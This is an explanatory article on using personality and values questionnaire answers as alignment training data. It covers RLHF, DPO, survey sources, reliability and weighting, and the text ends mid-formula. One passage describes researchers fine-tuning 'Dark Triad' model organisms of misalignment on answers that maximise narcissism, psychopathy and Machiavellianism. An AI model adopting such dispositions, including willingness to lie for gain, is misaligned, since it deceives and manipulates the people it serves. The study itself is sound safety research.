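# Questionnaire responses as preference data for language model alignment

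## What questionnaire answers and preference data are

Questionnaire responses are people's answers to fixed questions about their personality, values or attitudes. Psychologists and survey organisations have gathered them for decades to describe people. More recently, machine learning researchers have begun to use the same answers as training data to change how a language model behaves, such as what it advises, which side it takes in a dilemma and whose outlook it can represent.

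Questionnaire answers are of interest as preference data because such data are scarce. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, which makes it fluent but not a good assistant. Developers then usually tune it on many human judgments, each recording which of two model replies somebody preferred. These judgments are expensive. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts even a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. The judgments also work best when they concern replies from the model family being trained, so data bought earlier become less useful.

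Collecting preference data this way is practical for one general-purpose assistant, but not for a separate assistant for each person or country. Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, estimate that aligning a model like Llama 2 takes around 3 million sentences, far more than a single user will supply. The same user can finish a 120-item personality questionnaire in 10 to 20 minutes. For countries, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, separate the problem into "reach" (getting data on values from many countries) and "usability" (converting it into a form suitable for training). Large international surveys already have reach. Usability is harder because a survey answer is a choice from a few options, while preference training needs a prompt and two written replies.

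Another argument for using questionnaires on values is that they at least address the value by name. Agarwal and colleagues object that the existing collections mostly capture preferences over generic assistant replies and leave the values behind those preferences implicit. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) had made a similar complaint in *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*, arguing that a limited number of generic comparisons is a poor basis for learning a general pattern and that the people who make them contradict each other.

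### Items, ratings and trait scores

An item is one question or statement in a questionnaire, with its fixed answer options. The person who answers is a respondent. In personality questionnaires, the options usually form an ordered scale, and an answer on this scale is a rating. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of personality items, includes statements like "Am the life of the party". Respondents rate how accurately each statement describes them, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate).

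One item is weak evidence about anybody. Several together can measure a trait, a lasting tendency such as extraversion, which is one of the Big Five personality traits (the others are openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism). Some items point the opposite way: agreement with "Don't talk a lot" counts against extraversion. On a five-point scale the scorer replaces the rating *x* on such a reverse-scored item with 6 − *x*, and then adds everything up. Suppose a respondent, Ana, answers four of the IPIP extraversion items:

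| Item | Direction | Ana's rating | Value after scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | + | 2 | 2 |
| Don't talk a lot | − | 4 | 2 |
| Start conversations | + | 3 | 3 |
| Keep in the background | − | 5 | 1 |

Her trait score is 8, on a range from 4 to 20. (The full scale has ten items, five in each direction, so scores range from 10 to 50.) Reverse-scored items also limit the effect of careless answering. Someone who ticks "very accurate" for every item gets 5 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 12, the midpoint. If all four items were scored in the same direction, the same answers would give 20, the maximum score for extraversion.

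Value questionnaires can work in much the same way. The best-known set of values is psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten, which include security, achievement and benevolence. Questionnaires' scales differ in length, and according to IPIP, it hardly matters for measuring people whether there are three, five or seven options. The length does matter for a model that learns to output the digit, because 5 means full agreement on a five-point scale but less than full agreement on a seven-point scale.

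### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred. Labellers often give finer judgments, say on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce these to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The label records only which response the labeller found better, so the chosen response can still be bad or wrong.

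Questionnaire answers and preference data differ in what the person judges. Ana rated a sentence about herself, whereas a labeller compares two things a model wrote. *FaST* (2025) combines the two. In its "questionnaire", all users answer the same questions, but the options are four replies that GPT-4o generated, so each answer is a judgment on model outputs.

Preference pairs reach a model by one of two routes. The older one goes through a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, *r*, for how good the response is. The link between that number and people's choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

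$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers response *a* to response *b*, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. If the reward for *a* is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. Reinforcement learning then tunes the assistant towards responses with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, taste, the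 labeller's culture and the on-screen interface among the things that the single reward number combines.

The newer route is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced. It does without the separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning problem above has a known best solution: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues solved this relation for *r*. The reward then equals β times the log of how much likelier the tuned model makes a response than the starting model did, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley and Terry's formula subtracts one reward from another for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that contains nothing except the two language models:

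$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the dispreferred one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights θ, assigns to response *y* after prompt *x*. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before the training. ρ(*y*) is the ratio of the first probability to the second, so it is above 1 if training has made the response more likely and below 1 if it has made it less likely. β is a positive number that sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalized, log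 is the natural logarithm, and σ is the sigmoid, as before.

At the start of training, ρ equals 1 for both responses and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. The expression inside σ is then 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63. Since the loss depends only on the gap between the two values of log ρ, it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the other response's probability falls by a larger factor.

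Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is simpler than preference training. It trains a model to reproduce a given answer to a prompt by raising that answer's probability, and it uses no rejected response. In RLHF, SFT normally comes before preference training.

Both SFT and DPO can change all of a model's weights, but most questionnaire experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA). The original weights stay frozen, and training changes only a small addition to some of the weight matrices. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million. Adapters are small enough that researchers can keep many of them for one base model. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), for example, trains one for each Schwartz value on the same base model.

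Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. The vector points in a direction that researchers have linked to the behaviour they want. Zhu and colleagues store only about 1,000 numbers to do this.

### Four uses of one rating

Ana gave "Am the life of the party" a 2. The most literal way to use that answer is to train a model to reproduce the number. In SFT, the prompt contains the statement and the scale, and the target output is "2". *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) uses this format, with statements about values, a six-point scale and an instruction to reply with a single integer. Such training doesn't directly use the order of the scale. The loss depends only on how much probability the model gives to "2", so two models that give it the same probability have the same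 loss, even if one otherwise leans towards 3 and the other towards 5.

The rating can also become a preference pair once someone has written a request and two replies. In the pipeline of Agarwal and colleagues, a language model reads a respondent's demographic profile and answers, invents a realistic request for advice, and writes one reply that fits the answers and one that goes against them. For Ana, the request might come from a user whose colleagues want her to give the speech at a leaving party. The preferred reply suggests a card and a quiet word, and the dispreferred one tells her to take the microphone. Ana has read neither reply. She said that she isn't the life of the party, which doesn't imply that she wants an assistant to keep her away from parties. Plenty of shy people would want the opposite advice. Agarwal and colleagues guard against part of this problem by keeping only questions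 about what people ought to do. They drop 18 of 59 question groups because the answers describe the world or the respondent's own habits without implying any recommendation. Ana's rating would be dropped for the same reason, since it only describes what she is like.

A third possibility is to count the answer. If 30 of 100 respondents in Ana's region chose 2, including her, the group's response distribution (the share choosing each option) has 0.30 for that option. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, train models on such shares. The prompt names a group and a question, and training moves the model's probabilities for the answer options towards the group's actual proportions. Some earlier work kept only the most popular option and set all others to zero, which discards the answers of everyone who chose differently. Even the full shares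 don't connect Ana's 2 on this item with her 5 on "Keep in the background".

If the rating serves as evidence about a hidden trait, it matters only through that connection. Ana's 2 lowers the estimate of her extraversion a little, her other three answers lower it further, and we can use the estimate to predict things nobody asked her. Zhu and colleagues use answers this way. They fit a model to a person's 120 answers, then check it against the same person's answers to a longer, 300-item version that includes the 120. The risk is reading too much into the estimate. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that, for inferred preferences in general, a hidden component can predict people's choices well without corresponding to any stable value or social group.

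### Whose answer it is, and what it is for

Ana's rating came from a real person, as did the answers that Suh, Agarwal, Zhu and their colleagues use for training. But a training set can look exactly the same without containing any person's answers.

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on their own answers to questionnaires that psychologists use to measure narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. For each item they wrote "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever maximized the trait score. These are target answers, which a researcher chooses as what the model should give, whether or not any person would answer that way. The study also included 318 human participants for comparison, but none of their answers went into the training.

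A model can also fill in the questionnaire about itself. Nie and colleagues collect each model's own ratings by presenting every statement in several wordings and taking the majority answer. They then set the ratings for one chosen value to 1, the bottom of the scale, and keep the model's ratings for the other nine values. The training set therefore mixes target answers with the model's own and contains no answers from human respondents, even if it is labeled "survey data".

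The purposes differ too. One aim is to make a model answer as a particular person or group would, such as Ana or people in Malaysia. The test is whether the model matches the same people's answers to items left out of training. Wu and Bodhwani add that a single person and a population are separate targets, since a model can predict Ana's answers correctly and still be wrong about the spread of opinion around her. The other aim is to set the model's own dispositions, such as how cautious its advice is and whether it will lie for gain. The standard here is what the designers decided to build, not any respondent's answers, and the test is how the model behaves.

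Rafailov and colleagues distinguish between knowing what people believe and asserting it. If half of all people believe some misconception, a model should know this, but it should certainly not assert the misconception in half of its replies. The distinction is less clear for values. Agarwal and colleagues train a model on Indian respondents' answers, and the model's own advice changes, so people's answers set its dispositions. Yet they judge the result by whether evaluators in India find it typical of the country, which tests how well the model reflects people's values there.

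### What "cheap" and "dense" would have to mean

Questionnaire data is cheap only if the whole process, from obtaining answers to checking the training data and tuning the model, costs less than getting the same change in behaviour from judgments on model outputs. Answers already in a public file cost almost nothing to obtain, but Suh and colleagues describe surveys as costly and slow, with careful calibration needed to correct for who was sampled and who failed to respond. Converting answers into training data adds the expense of running models to write scenarios and paying people to check them.

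Questionnaire answers are dense in the sense that each one can carry more information than a choice between two responses. Such a choice carries at most one bit, while a choice among five options carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so 120 items have a ceiling of roughly 279 bits per person. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes comparisons as easy to collect but low in information, and scores as richer but harder to collect. Those scores rate model outputs, however, whereas a self-rating gives information about the respondent and may leave open most of what an assistant should do. The ceiling is also far above what anyone gets in practice, because items overlap. Once Ana has said that she keeps in the background, her answer to "Don't talk a lot" is fairly predictable. This overlap makes trait scores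 reliable, but it also makes the answers partly redundant as data.

A useful definition of "dense" therefore has to be about behaviour. An answer is dense if training on it determines many of the model's choices outside the questionnaire, in advice, moral judgments or decisions, in the way the person or the designer wanted. This requires transfer, meaning that a change trained in one format, such as ratings, shows up in another. The number of training examples doesn't measure density. Agarwal and colleagues turn the answers of 2,000 people into roughly half a million preference pairs, about 250 for each respondent. These pairs don't contain 250 separate facts about each respondent, because the survey supplied a few dozen groups of answers and language models supplied the rest.

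## Where the answers come from and how good they are

Researchers who train models on questionnaire answers usually reuse data that psychologists, pollsters and websites collected for other purposes. Any flaws in that data carry over into the training data.

### Personality tests on the open web

One large source of personality data is a university website that offers visitors two inventories made of IPIP items. The longer one, the IPIP-NEO-300, imitates a commercial inventory, the NEO PI-R. It covers the Big Five and, within each, six narrower traits called facets, such as anxiety and anger within neuroticism. Each facet has ten items. In *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, Johnson (2014) created the shorter inventory, the IPIP-NEO-120, using 21,588 people's answers to the long form. Johnson repeatedly removed the item that correlated least with the rest of its facet until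 four remained. Johnson also checked for near-duplicates and replaced "Don't like the idea of change" with "Prefer variety to routine" because the shortened form already included "Dislike changes".

Respondents found the site on their own, through search engines or word of mouth, and got a description of their personality in return for answering. After screening, 307,313 respondents remained for the long form and 619,150 for the short one. In both groups, about 60% were women and the average age was 25. A similar web project, which supplied the data for *The Well-Being Benefits of Person-Culture Match Are Contingent on Basic Personality Traits*, drew 2.7 million people, 62% of them women, with an average age of 25.5.

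The site's questionnaires are in English only. Kajonius and Johnson (2019), in *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality*, used the responses of 320,128 American adults, just over half of the short-form data. They doubt that the sample represents even Americans. People who seek out a personality test tend to be interested in psychology, and probably score unusually high on facets such as intellect, emotionality and altruism.

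Zhu and colleagues built their benchmark, PAPI, on the long-form file. They date the tests to between 1998 and 2019, but Johnson had already published the same total number of respondents, with the same split between men and women, in May 2014. Each person answered the 120 shared items only once, as part of the long form, although Zhu and colleagues describe the respondents as having completed both inventories. Predicting the long form from the short one therefore means predicting at most 180 new answers, all from the same sitting.

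The PAPI paper also gives two different completion times, 10 to 20 minutes and 30 to 50 minutes. The inventory's own documentation doesn't resolve the discrepancy. *Beyond Words*, a study of speech and personality, cites Johnson's article for 10 to 20 minutes, but the article gives no time. *Personality traits across countries* (Kajonius and Mac Giolla, 2017) reports that visitors who took the short form spent an average of 20 to 30 minutes on the site, which may include reading the feedback. The most likely explanation is that 10 to 20 minutes refers to 120 items and 30 to 50 minutes to 300, which would put both at 5 to 10 seconds per item.

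PAPI's other source is the Short Dark Triad, which measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy with nine items each. Kaggle's *Short Dark Triad Responses* holds 18,192 completed forms from OpenPsychometrics.org, a nonprofit site where anyone can take the test. Besides the 27 answers, Baselight's listing of the file has only two columns, one for the visitor's country and one for whether they came from the site's front page, a Google search or elsewhere. Researchers therefore can't reweight the respondents by age or sex to resemble a wider population.

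### National surveys, polls and free text

The World Values Survey (WVS) has run seven waves since 1981. In each participating country, a team draws a national sample of adults, and trained interviewers question them, mostly face to face. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, count 66 countries in the latest wave, with more than 1,000 respondents each. The organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that is the first language of at least 15% of a country's population, which came to more than 50 translations. They reuse the old translations of repeated questions so that a change in wording doesn't look like a change in opinion.

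The Integrated Values Survey (IVS) combines the WVS with the European Values Study. The joint release of the two surveys' latest rounds has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) prepares WVS data from 93,279 respondents, who answered an average of 242 of 253 questions about values.

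A sample of 1,000 people per country is large enough to estimate a national average but small for estimating the views of subgroups. If half of 1,000 randomly chosen respondents agree with an item, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. For a subgroup of 50, such as young women in one region, it is about 14 points. A model trained to match the subgroup's response distribution would also fit a lot of sampling noise.

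For the United States, the most used source is the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Pew recruits members mainly by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, and they answer its polls online. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) turned 1,498 questions from these polls into a dataset called OpinionQA. The questions come from 15 polls, so the dataset is better for comparing groups than for describing individuals in detail.

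Unlike these sources, the PRISM survey asks people what they want from an AI. Respondents imagine that they are instructing a language model and describe in two to five sentences how it should and shouldn't behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the replies of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, including samples that matched the census in Britain and the United States. The median respondent took 13 minutes to complete the whole survey of about 20 questions, and the average reply is 40 words long, so the replies probably reflect what came to mind first.

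Ana's rating described her but left open what an assistant should do. Free text avoids this problem, but somebody has to interpret it. Two people independently coded the PRISM replies for values, and their agreement was only 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, the replies revealed different ideas of truthfulness, which was the most common request at 49%. Some respondents meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted the model to voice unpopular views. A fixed item about truthful AI would have hidden these differences, because all of these respondents could have ticked "strongly agree".

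| Source | Items | Time per person | Who answered | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPIP-NEO-120 | 120 | 10–30 minutes | Web volunteers | Items in the public domain, answers openly available |
| IPIP-NEO-300 | 300 | Probably 30–50 minutes | Web volunteers | As above |
| Short Dark Triad | 27 | About 3 minutes | Web visitors | Answers free to download |
| WVS | About 280 | Roughly an hour | National samples | Free for non-commercial use, no redistribution |
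| American Trends Panel | Varies by poll | Varies by poll | Panel from random US addresses | Free after registration |
| PRISM survey | About 20, some of them free text | 13 minutes | Crowdworkers | Creative Commons licence |

Permission to use a questionnaire doesn't by itself cover people's answers to it. IPIP's *Obtaining Permission*, which Zhu and colleagues rely on, allows anyone to use the items for any purpose, commercial or not, but doesn't mention respondents' answers. The better support for using the answers is that Johnson announced a plan to place them in the public domain, and that Kajonius and Johnson later shared them through an open archive. The WVS is more restrictive, which matters to a company that wants to sell the resulting model.

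### What spoils the answers

Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence. Johnson measured it with 29 pairs of opposites, such as "Trust others" and "Distrust people". Someone who answers these pairs consistently averages about 3 on the five-point scale, while someone who agrees with both statements averages more. In a sample of several hundred residents of Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, the averages ranged from 2.55 to 3.66.

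The usual remedy for acquiescence is to reverse half of the items. The IPIP-NEO-120 doesn't do this for every trait, because Johnson gave priority to items that correlate strongly with each other. For neuroticism, agreement raises the score on 17 items and lowers it on 7. If the most acquiescent person in the sample rated every statement 0.66 too high, the errors on 14 items would cancel, and the other ten items would make the neuroticism score 6.6 points too high on a scale from 24 to 120. Agreeableness has the opposite imbalance, so the same person's agreeableness score would be 6.6 points too low.

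Johnson thinks acquiescence hardly matters in practice, and tested a correction for it. The correction subtracts each respondent's average on the 58 paired items from all their ratings, then divides by the spread of their answers. It reduced the scores' average correlation with ratings by acquaintances from 0.46 to 0.08. That drop is suspiciously large for a correction that shifts ratings by less than a point before rescaling them. A mistake in scoring the corrected items would explain it at least as well as acquiescence being harmless, so the result is weak evidence for Johnson's view.

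People also change their answers to look good, and how much they do so depends on what is at stake. Birkeland and colleagues (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, found that job applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness than non-applicants, but only about 0.1 higher on extraversion. Anonymous visitors to a website have nobody to impress, though they can still flatter themselves. In the Oregon sample, self-ratings matched acquaintances' ratings best on openness (a correlation of 0.57) and worst on agreeableness (0.33), which is consistent with self-flattery but doesn't prove it. If users knew that their answers would set an assistant's behaviour, some would probably describe the assistant they want instead of themselves.

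Forced choice is the standard defence. The respondent sees two equally flattering statements, perhaps "Make friends easily" and "Keep my promises", and picks the one that fits better. But simple forced choice only ranks traits within a person, so someone who is very sociable and very dutiful can give the same answers as someone who is neither. *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* instead words the items more neutrally, so that agreeing with them is neither as flattering nor as embarrassing.

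Careless answers are easier to catch. Johnson removed duplicate forms and those with signs of inattention, too many blanks or contradictory answers, which cut the long-form file by 8% and the short-form file by 10%. Duplicates can be the larger problem where people have a reason to submit again. *The story of subject naught* (2005) describes a web survey in which researchers rejected 124 of 1,150 responses. Of these, 119 were repeat submissions, and 65 came from a single participant, who would have counted as 65 people in unfiltered training data.

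Questionnaire length had little visible effect on consistency among the volunteers in Johnson's data who finished and passed the screening. The data include the same 120 items from people who answered all 300 and from people who answered only the 120. On the alpha coefficient explained below, neuroticism scored 0.90 in both groups, and openness scored 0.82 in the long form and 0.81 in the short one. This is only a rough check for the carelessness one would expect towards the end of a long form, because many of those who got tired may have left. Paid respondents have more reason to stay and click through.

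Common safeguards are attention checks, such as "Choose 'very inaccurate' for this statement", and minimum response times. The researchers behind the neutrally worded scales deleted "a rather large number" of crowdworkers who took under two seconds per item or repeated the same answers. IPIP suggests counting how often each person uses each option and checking whether they answer near-synonyms alike and opposites differently, but warns that the value of such checks is very controversial. Kajonius and Mac Giolla got virtually the same results with and without a second cleaning of the short-form file.

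People in different countries may also use the same scale differently, which complicates comparisons between countries. Kajonius and Mac Giolla cite a comparison in which American and Dutch respondents with the same level of a trait tended to give different ratings on up to a fifth of the items for that trait. In their own analysis of 22 countries, they tested how well the intended structure of items and facets fitted the answers, using an index on which 0.90 is a common minimum. For extraversion, the index was 0.88 in the United States and 0.75 in China.

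A common remedy, which Schwartz recommends for his value questionnaires, is to subtract each respondent's average rating so that only their relative priorities remain. Researchers can also test whether items work the same way everywhere and drop those that don't. For personality, though, there may be little national difference to recover, since country explained less than 2% of the variation in traits. That figure is probably an underestimate because the respondents were volunteers who could all answer in English. Even so, a model tuned to the "Chinese" or "German" Big Five profile would describe few individuals there well, and part of that profile might reflect how people use the rating scale. The WVS also covers subjects such as religion, on which countries differ much more.

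### Reliability and the limit on predicting one person

Even an honest and attentive respondent doesn't give exactly the same answers twice. Suppose Ana and four others answer her four extraversion items, and take the questionnaire again a month later. The table shows their values after reversing the items that need it:

| Respondent | Life of the party | Don't talk a lot | Start conversations | Keep in the background | Total | Total a month later |
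|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 | 12 |
| Chloe | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Eva | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the two totals. Three people scored the same both times, but Ben and Chloe swapped places, so the correlation is 0.82.

Cronbach's alpha needs only one sitting. It measures how far the items rise and fall together across respondents:

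$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_T^2}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of items, $s_i^2$ is the variance of item *i* across respondents, and $s_T^2$ is the variance of the total. If the items were uncorrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0. In the example, the item variances are 2.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, which sum to 6, and the variance of the total is 12.5. Alpha is therefore 4/3 × (1 − 6/12.5), or about 0.69.

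A high alpha doesn't guarantee that answers are stable over time. A bad week could lower all four of Ana's answers together, so they would still be consistent with each other but her retest answers would be different. Alpha also increases when questions repeat each other, so asking about dislike of change twice in nearly the same words would raise it.

In the sample of 619,150, alpha was between 0.81 and 0.90 for the Big Five and between 0.63 and 0.88 for the four-item facets. *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding* reports broadly similar figures for the Big Five in other groups, with 0.68 to 0.88 among prison inmates and 0.75 to 0.86 among workers. At an alpha of 0.75, the typical error in one person's score is half a standard deviation, so a respondent who is exactly average on a facet can easily score noticeably high or low. Johnson considers the facet scales good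 enough for research but probably not for important decisions about individuals, and fitting a model to one person is closer to such a decision than to research.

Single ratings are noisier still. If four items have an alpha of 0.75, the average correlation between two of them is about 0.43. Predictions based only on a person's true level on the facet would then correlate with their rating on one item at about 0.65, the square root of 0.43. Knowing the person's more specific tastes, such as that they love museums but can't stand poetry, would improve the predictions.

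How consistently people answer the same item limits how well their answers can be predicted. If two answers given a month apart correlate at 0.65, and the random errors on the two days are unrelated, no prediction of the person's lasting tendencies can correlate with either answer at more than √0.65, or about 0.81. Predictions from other answers in the same sitting can go a little higher, because the day's mood affects all of them. This is possible with PAPI, because each respondent gives all their answers in one sitting.

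The best possible predictor can match people's exact answers more often than people repeat them, because it guesses each person's most common answer, whereas a retest compares two answers that may both be unusual for that person. If people give the same answer 60% of the time when asked twice, the best possible predictor would be right between 60% and 77% of the time.

Neither Johnson's files nor the WVS include a retest of the same people, so a respondent's own inconsistency counts as model error in benchmarks built on them. Jiang and colleagues predicted WVS answers by taking the majority view among the people whose other answers were most similar. This was right for 59% of the detailed answers, and for 74% after they merged the options into broader positions. Without a retest, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 26% was predictable.

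## Combining and weighting many people's answers

Random errors in individual answers mostly cancel out when a thousand respondents are averaged. Groups are therefore easier to measure than individuals, and much of the work on training with survey data uses groups, usually countries. But a training example normally has room for only one answer, so someone has to decide how to combine a thousand answers into one.

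### What a single label leaves out

Suppose 100 people rate a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and 45 choose 1, 5 choose 2, 10 choose 3 and 40 choose 4. The mean is 2.45. The median, halfway between the 50th and 51st answers in order, is 2.5. The mode, or most common answer, is 1. You can't tell from any of these numbers that the group is split into two camps. If a researcher rounds the mean to get a valid option, the label is 2, which only five people chose. A group in which 55 people choose 2 and 45 choose 3 also has a mean of 2.45, though nobody in it feels strongly.

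The mode is also unstable when a group is split. If three people switch from 1 to 4, the mean rises by only 0.09, but the mode moves from one end of the scale to the other.

As a single guess, the mode gets the most exact matches, the mean has the lowest squared error, and the median has the lowest absolute error. In the split group, a guess of 2 or 3 is off by 1.35 points on average, while a guess of 1 is off by 1.45. So a model that may give only one answer, and gets partial credit for near misses, scores best by choosing a middle answer that almost no one in the group chose.

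The response distribution (0.45, 0.05, 0.10, 0.40) shows the split. Agarwal and colleagues avoid group labels in another way, by sampling individual respondents and writing preference pairs for each.

### Survey weights

Any of these summaries can be wrong if the sample doesn't resemble the population. Suppose a sample has 70 women and 30 men, but the population is half women and half men. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, so each woman counts as 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71 people, and each man as 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. If 60% of the women and 30% of the men agree with an item, a majority of the sample agrees (51%), but the weighted agreement is only 45%.

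Weighting makes estimates noisier because some people's answers count more than others'. By the usual approximation, these 100 weighted answers give an estimate about as precise as 84 answers from a simple random sample would. Weighting also can't correct for differences between the 30 men who responded and the men who didn't.

Little alignment work uses such weights. The clearest exception is Suh and colleagues, who use the weights that Pew supplies for each respondent in each poll. They compute the share of a group choosing option *a* as

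$$\pi(a) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[x_i = a]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $x_i$ is respondent *i*'s answer, $w_i$ is that person's weight, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the answer is *a* and 0 otherwise. They give this formula when explaining how much human samples vary, and presumably use the same shares as training targets. The weights only apply within a group, however. Across groups, Suh and colleagues use the same number of training examples for each, so Muslims, who made up 0.7% of respondents in one of the polls, affect training as much as white Americans, who made up 66%. This makes sense for predicting each group separately, but would be wrong for a model meant to represent the country as a whole.

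Weights aren't always needed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares real respondents with language models that answer as people with the same profiles. Its main analysis leaves out weights because it examines how profiles relate to answers and doesn't estimate a population's views. Adding weights changed little. The share of variation in answers that the profile predicts fell from 0.192 to 0.179 for people and from 0.731 to 0.730 for GPT-5-mini.

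Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, had language models predict how various demographic groups in a country would answer, then combined the predictions in proportion to population, equally, or with more weight on smaller groups. Equal weighting did slightly better overall than the other two. With Qwen3-14B, its error was 0.276, against 0.284 for population weights. This is weak evidence against weighting real respondents, because the predictions happened to be less accurate for the larger groups, and the researchers estimated group sizes by treating characteristics such as education and religion as independent.

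### Averaging a country and rewriting the questions

In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) set a pattern that later work has followed. They chose 50 World Values Survey questions on topics such as religion, migration and security, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the average answers from nine cultures, which they defined by language. The Arabic labels average the answers from Jordan and Iraq, and the Spanish labels average the answers from Mexico and Argentina. For the claim that men make better political leaders than women, the label is "Strongly agree" for Arabic and "Disagree" for English.

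Models trained on the 50 questions alone got better at some tasks and worse at others, so Li and colleagues expanded the data. They had GPT-4 write five versions of each question, swapped in synonyms to make two variants of each version, and gave every variant the original question's label. This produced 500 new examples per culture, and fine-tuning a model on them cost about $6.

They used an automatic similarity check to discard rewrites that were too far from the original, but some rewrites that changed the meaning still passed. In one of their examples, the goal of making one's parents proud becomes bringing "vanity" to them. Still, 50 human judges gave a sample of 100 rewrites an average of 4.6 out of 5 for similarity.

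The 500 generated examples are different wordings that still contain only 50 answers per culture. Performance was best with 500 and worse on every task with 1,000.

The tuned models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average across 59 test sets. But nearly all of these tests involve judging whether a text is offensive, hateful, biased, spam or similar, so they barely measure whether the model's advice would suit people in the country. Li and colleagues also had Gemini Pro compare answers to 65 open-ended questions, and it preferred the tuned model in eight of the nine cultures. They consider the tuned models' clear opinions an improvement on GPT-3.5, which weighed several perspectives. However, training on a single label per question teaches a model to give one clear opinion even where people in the country disagree.

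### Training on the whole distribution

Suh and colleagues train on the response distribution instead. Their loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human shares $p_H$ to the model's probabilities for the answer options, $p_\theta$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_H \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_a p_H(a)\,\log\frac{p_H(a)}{p_\theta(a)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions match, and large when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose. For the split group above, a model that gives 97% to option 1 and 1% to each of the others has a loss of 1.44, mostly because it gives so little probability to option 4, which 40 people chose. A model that gives every option 25% has a loss of 0.28.

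The order of the two distributions affects the loss. The formula in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) reverses the order, so the model's probabilities weight the sum. The same two models then have losses of 0.67 and 0.37, so the penalty for overlooking one of the camps is much smaller.

To measure success, Suh and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. Think of each distribution as a pile of earth spread over the answer options. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. For an ordered scale with *K* options, it can be computed as

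$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \big|F_H(k) - F_\theta(k)\big|$$

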